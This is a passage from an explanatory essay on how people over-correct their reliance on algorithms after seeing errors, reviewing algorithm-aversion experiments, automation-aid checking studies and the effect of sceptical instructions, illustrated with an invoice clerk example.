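Green would go further and require institutions to show that oversight works. Before a government agency adopted an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight was effective. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it.

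Suppose an agency wants each employee to check 200 decisions in an eight-hour day, which allows less than two and a half minutes each. Under Green's proposal, the agency would have to test people working at that pace on cases with known errors. If they caught only one error in ten, the agency could not claim that their signatures made the system safe, and would have to reduce the caseload or give up the plan.

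## Over-correction after errors and warnings

An accounts clerk learns on Monday that an invoice she paid on Friday, as the invoice software had recommended, was a fraud. For the rest of the week she holds half of the invoices the software recommends paying, and her manager emails the whole office telling them to treat its recommendations with suspicion.

The clerk has over-corrected if she has cut back her use of the software more than its reliability justifies. To judge whether she has, we need to know how much one error should change her estimate of that reliability.

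### What one error is worth

Suppose the clerk's experience of the software amounts to 90 right recommendations and 10 wrong ones, so she thinks it is right 90% of the time. After one more error, her estimate should be

$$\frac{90}{90 + 10 + 1} \approx 89\%$$

Halving her estimate would take 100 errors in a row. A colleague who has seen only 9 right recommendations and 1 wrong one also starts at 90%, but the same error should lower his estimate to about 82%, because he has less evidence. A strong reaction to an error therefore makes more sense in the first week with a system than in the third year.

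This calculation treats all invoices alike, but the fraudulent one had a newly changed account number. Suppose the clerk had thought there was a 5% chance that the software is right on only half of such invoices, and a 95% chance that it is right on 90% of them. The error should raise that 5% to about 21%, which lowers her estimate of the software's accuracy on these invoices from 88% to 82%. A second error of the same kind would lower it to 67%. Her estimate for all other invoices should hardly move. So she has good reason to check every changed account number, but holding half of all invoices is over-correction.

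However, a small change in belief can justify a large change in behaviour if many invoices are close to the point where paying stops being worthwhile. And if she had been treating the software as 99% reliable when it was 90% reliable, a large drop may only have brought her to the right level.

### Betting on the worse forecaster

The best-known evidence of over-correction comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with 2,367 people. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school and predicted how well real past students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. Before the main task, one group saw 15 of the model's forecasts and their results, another made 15 forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

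Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for the next ten students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual percentile earned a dollar. On average, the model's forecasts would have earned people $1.78, and their own forecasts $1.38.

In all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. This was true even of people who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts, although 83% of them had watched the model do better. Seeing human forecasts go wrong did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human.

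The effect varied in strength. In two experiments, people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, and human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In the smaller experiment, the effect was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model do better (*p* = .11). Dietvorst and colleagues had also seen weaker results in similar earlier studies, so they repeated the experiment with 1,036 people and found a clear effect.

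Participants in the first experiment also estimated how often each method's forecasts would fall within five percentiles:

| | Saw no forecasts | Saw the model's | Saw both | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's forecasts | 46.5% | 28.2% | 36.7% | 17.8% |
| Their own forecasts | 37.0% | 32.7% | 31.6% | 13.8% |

(The actual figures follow from the bonuses that each method would have earned.)

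By these figures, people started out far too optimistic about the model, and those who saw its forecasts remained too optimistic afterwards. Their mistake was in how they compared the model with human forecasters. People who had seen only the model's forecasts lowered their opinion of it but still believed that a third of their own forecasts would succeed. Those who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own still rated the model above themselves on average, yet were among the least likely to choose it. Across the five experiments, most people who had equal confidence in the model and the human chose to bet on the human.

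So people over-corrected more in their choices than in their beliefs, although they gave these estimates after choosing and some may have adjusted them to match their choices. The clerk could make the same mistake. She can learn something about the software from a fraud it missed, but not how many frauds she would have missed without it.

Participants also had to use the model for every student or for none, so someone who doubted it on a few students couldn't overrule it only on those, as the clerk can. Prahl and Van Swol (2017) report in *Understanding algorithm aversion* that researchers have tried to increase trust by letting people slightly modify a forecast. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied this remedy in a follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018).

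### Bad advice from a person or a computer

Testing whether people are especially unforgiving of machines requires comparing their reactions to bad advice from machines and from humans. Prahl and Van Swol did this with forecasting advice. After receiving bad advice, people reduced their use of the automated adviser significantly more than their use of the human one. The researchers did not replicate the earlier finding that people generally use human advice more.

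If people start out using human and automated advice about equally, an aversion that appears only after an error seems to be a reaction to the error, not a general dislike of computers. In *Mortal Versus Machine* (Prahl, 2018), a dissertation that includes this study and two later ones, people again judged automated advisers more harshly than human ones after bad advice. The difference was larger when the automated adviser had replaced a human. An office that has just replaced an experienced colleague with software may therefore see an especially strong reaction to the software's first mistake.

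*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Renier and colleagues in which people lost trust in algorithms more quickly after errors, whatever the context or severity. It also cites a 2007 paper by Madhavan and Wiegmann, which reports that people more readily excuse the same mistakes in humans.

There is also evidence against over-correction. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites experiments by Jaap Dijkstra and colleagues in which people agreed with an argument more often when they thought it came from an "expert system" than from a human. In Dijkstra's 1999 study, they still did so after seeing the system make errors. In Logg and colleagues' own experiments, people generally gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person. Collins's *Algorithm aversion* reports that this preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's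 estimate and their own. It also weakened among experienced forecasters, who took less of the algorithm's advice than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

People's attachment to their own judgment could explain part of this disagreement. Dietvorst and colleagues noticed that people were more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was another participant's forecasts rather than their own, although this comes from comparing two separate experiments. Attachment can't be the whole explanation, because people in both experiments were less willing to bet on the model after seeing it err.

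Researchers also use "algorithm aversion" to mean different things. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, counts any failure to follow correct advice as algorithm aversion. When the advice was correct, each group failed to follow it about 45% of the time, which was significantly more common than following incorrect advice. This is evidence of under-reliance, but it doesn't show how people react to an error they have seen, so it neither replicates nor contradicts Dietvorst's result.

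### Why machines might get less forgiveness

A common explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect and feel let down when they aren't. Expectations were high in the larger airline experiment. People who had seen no forecasts thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6 right. Those who had seen its forecasts expected about 15.

But people overestimated themselves just as much. Those who had seen no forecasts expected to get about 17 states exactly right, and people actually got about 2. After seeing their own results, they expected about 8. Their expectations of themselves had also fallen by half, yet their confidence in their own forecasts did not significantly decline. In the smaller airline experiment, people who had seen the model's forecasts said afterwards that it had done about as well as they expected. Disappointment may still matter, but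 these figures don't explain why it would reduce people's confidence only in the model.

Dietvorst and colleagues did test a related idea, that people choose human forecasts because they think a human is more likely to be exactly right. The idea failed because people in every condition thought the model was more likely to make a perfect prediction.

People might also be harsher on machines because they think machines can't learn. Participants rated humans as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If the clerk expects the software to miss the same fraud next month but expects to catch it herself, she has a good reason to forgive her own mistake sooner. However, these ratings were exploratory, and the researchers did not test whether these beliefs influenced anyone's choice.

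Anger and betrayal are so far only suggestions. In *Algorithm Aversion*, participants could describe their thoughts and feelings about the model in their own words, but there was no scale for either emotion. Lower confidence did not fully account for the drop in bets on the model, and the researchers wonder whether their questions missed some of people's "disdain" for it. Prahl cites research on robots in which people came to feel guilt or betrayal, and in his own studies they were less happy to receive advice from an automated adviser. That is not the same as being angry at an error. (Shirase's failure to find an effect of induced emotions doesn't settle this, because those feelings came before the errors and had nothing to do with them.)

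Anticipated regret is another untested possibility. The clerk may expect to feel worse about missing a second fraud because she followed the software than about missing one on her own. An experimenter could test this by telling only some participants that they would later learn how the option they rejected had performed. If anticipated regret matters, those participants should choose differently from the rest.

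Errors on tasks that people find easy may damage trust more than other errors. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, cite a 2006 paper by Madhavan and colleagues whose title reports that such failures undermine trust in automated aids. This reaction is partly reasonable, because an error on an easy case may indicate a basic fault in how the system handles the task. But the tasks that are hard for machines are often different from those that are hard for people. Software that misreads a smudged date a person could easily read may still be better than a clerk at spotting duplicate invoices.

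### After an early failure

A person who has seen a system fail can reject or check more of its outputs. Manzey and colleagues studied how 88 engineering students checked a diagnostic aid's outputs, using the same aid and simulated life-support system as Reichenbach's experiment on sleep loss. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then made 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before giving every student a wrong one at the end.

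In the long sessions, which lasted about two hours, students who had experienced the early failure opened 97.4% of the gauges and graphs they needed to verify the correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the other students. This difference lasted for the whole session. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly as the aid got diagnoses right, though it never reached the level of the students who had seen no failure. A manager who surveyed these students after an hour and a half might have concluded that the effect of the failure was wearing off, even though they were still checking more than the others.

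More careful checking seems to have paid off at the end. Only 2 of the 44 students who had experienced a failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. But the result looks less secure when we separate the short sessions from the long ones:

| Followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No early failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
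| Early failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the two groups differed by one student. These numbers are too small to show whether the protection lasts even two hours, and at work it would have to last for months.

Checking the gauges was also not always enough to catch a wrong diagnosis. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened every gauge they needed. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what those gauges had shown, 4 of the 5 could not report the readings correctly. Some remembered a normal reading when the real one was far too low. In the first experiment in the same paper, 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had also looked at everything they needed. Students who caught the error had spent longer on the readings that contradicted the aid.

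People can look at an output without taking it in, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking but not seeing". This is a problem for any rule that tells people to check each output, because they can follow the rule this way.

### Telling people to be sceptical

Sending the manager's email is much easier than arranging for the software to fail. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a similar instruction on 131 people in four experiments, two in a laboratory at Paderborn University and two online. Some participants judged whether photographs were real or AI-generated, and others sorted coloured shapes into two categories by rules they had to work out. They classified 216 pictures alone, then classified them again on another day while seeing what they thought was an AI system's classification.

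All participants heard that the system was good at the task but could make errors. One group also heard that human intuition is a useful guide to errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the system. The classifications were at first about 90% accurate. In the middle third of the session, accuracy fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45%, then returned to 90%.

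The instruction made almost no difference:

| | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right classifications | 85.9% | 85.1% |
| Accepted wrong classifications | 46.0% | 44.2% |
| Telling right classifications from wrong (*d′*) | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| Final answers correct | 79.4% | 79.2% |

(The last two rows follow from the published counts. The paper also reports how often people switched to the system's answer, but two of its tables have the "yes" and "no" columns for switching the wrong way round.)

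The classifications were correct 79.7% of the time over the whole session, so people who accepted all of them would have done slightly better than either group. Participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they lost as much by rejecting correct classifications as they gained by rejecting incorrect ones.

Peters and Scharlau used signal detection theory differently. Their *d′* measures how well someone sorts the pictures, for example into real and fake, rather than how well they judge the advice. They calculated it for each person with and without the system's help and took the difference. A person who copied every classification the system made would improve greatly on pictures where it was right and get much worse where it was wrong. Someone who judged the advice perfectly would improve where the system was right and get no worse where it was wrong.

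Both groups fell between these extremes. With the neutral instruction, *d′* rose by about 1.5 where the advice was right and fell by 0.68 where it was wrong. With the sceptical instruction, it rose by 1.4 and fell by 0.64. The difference in gains was credible, but the difference in losses could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the sceptical instruction worsened performance. This describes the tendency fairly, but the overall difference was tiny (a gain of 0.85 with the sceptical instruction and 0.89 without it), and the instruction seemed to help in one of the four experiments.

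A sterner instruction might have made people accept far fewer classifications without making them better at telling right ones from wrong ones, as second opinions did with film reviews. Suppose it had cut acceptance of right classifications from 86% to 70% and left that ability unchanged. People would then have accepted about 26% of the wrong ones, and the share of correct answers would have dropped from 79% to about 71%.

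Whether that is a bad result depends on what each kind of error costs. If the same people reviewed 100 invoices, 80 of them legitimate, and each bad payment cost $1,000 and each needless hold $50, the sterner instruction would cut the cost of their mistakes from about $9,800 to $6,400. The manager's email could therefore save money even though his staff would be wrong more often. The saving would come from holding more invoices, including 13 more legitimate ones, rather than from getting better at recognising fraud.

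The same experiments also test over-correction, because the advice became much worse halfway through. People performed worse during this period because wrong classifications misled them, then returned to their earlier level when the advice improved. They had not learned to reject wrong advice, but they had not stopped using the system either. They may have missed many of the errors, though the researchers did not measure whether they noticed them. Dietvorst's participants, by contrast, saw the true result after every forecast.

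It is unclear whether trust rose or fell after the advice got worse. According to the paper's abstract, trust rose and distrust fell, but the opposite is reported in the results, discussion and conclusion. The printed regression figures fit the abstract if the researchers coded the time points as they describe, but a fall in trust is much easier to believe. Until the researchers correct the contradiction, the experiment is better evidence about what people did than about how much they trusted the system.

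Chatbots often carry a warning that their answers may be wrong. Peters and Scharlau cite a 2024 study by Metzger and colleagues in which a disclaimer shown before a conversation did not change people's attitudes to the chatbot's answers. They also cite a study by Bo and colleagues in which disclaimers that stayed on the screen throughout reduced over-reliance. Those disclaimers may have worked because they stayed visible, though people might eventually ignore a permanent notice as they ignore frequent alarms.

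### Warnings and practice with failures

Sceptical instructions may do little when people have nothing to check. The Paderborn participants had only the picture to go on, and caution does not make a convincing fake look less real. In Kupfer's hiring experiment, a warning about errors did lead to more thorough checking, but people there could open the applicants' details. The life-support students could open gauges that plainly contradicted a wrong diagnosis, and they had spent hours learning to read them.

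A warning may be weaker than experience. Reichenbach had told her students that the aid was not perfect, yet 7 of the 16 who encountered its error during the day still followed it. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey in which people who had never experienced the aid's failures, for example during training, were more likely to rely on its diagnoses without verifying them properly. A warning usually doesn't show people what a wrong output looks like or that a check can expose it, as experiencing a failure does.

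The clerk's manager could replace his email with an hour of practice on old invoices, including some frauds that the software had recommended paying. The clerk would try to find the frauds, then see which she had missed. He should also include plenty of correct recommendations and show her how often she was wrong to overrule the software. If she practiced mostly on the software's mistakes, she would learn to think it is much worse than it is.

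None of these experiments compared a warning with such practice on the same task. A good comparison would measure how many right outputs people rejected as well as how many wrong ones they caught, and would test the same people again several weeks later. The life-support experiment measured only how many wrong outputs people caught, and it followed them for an afternoon.
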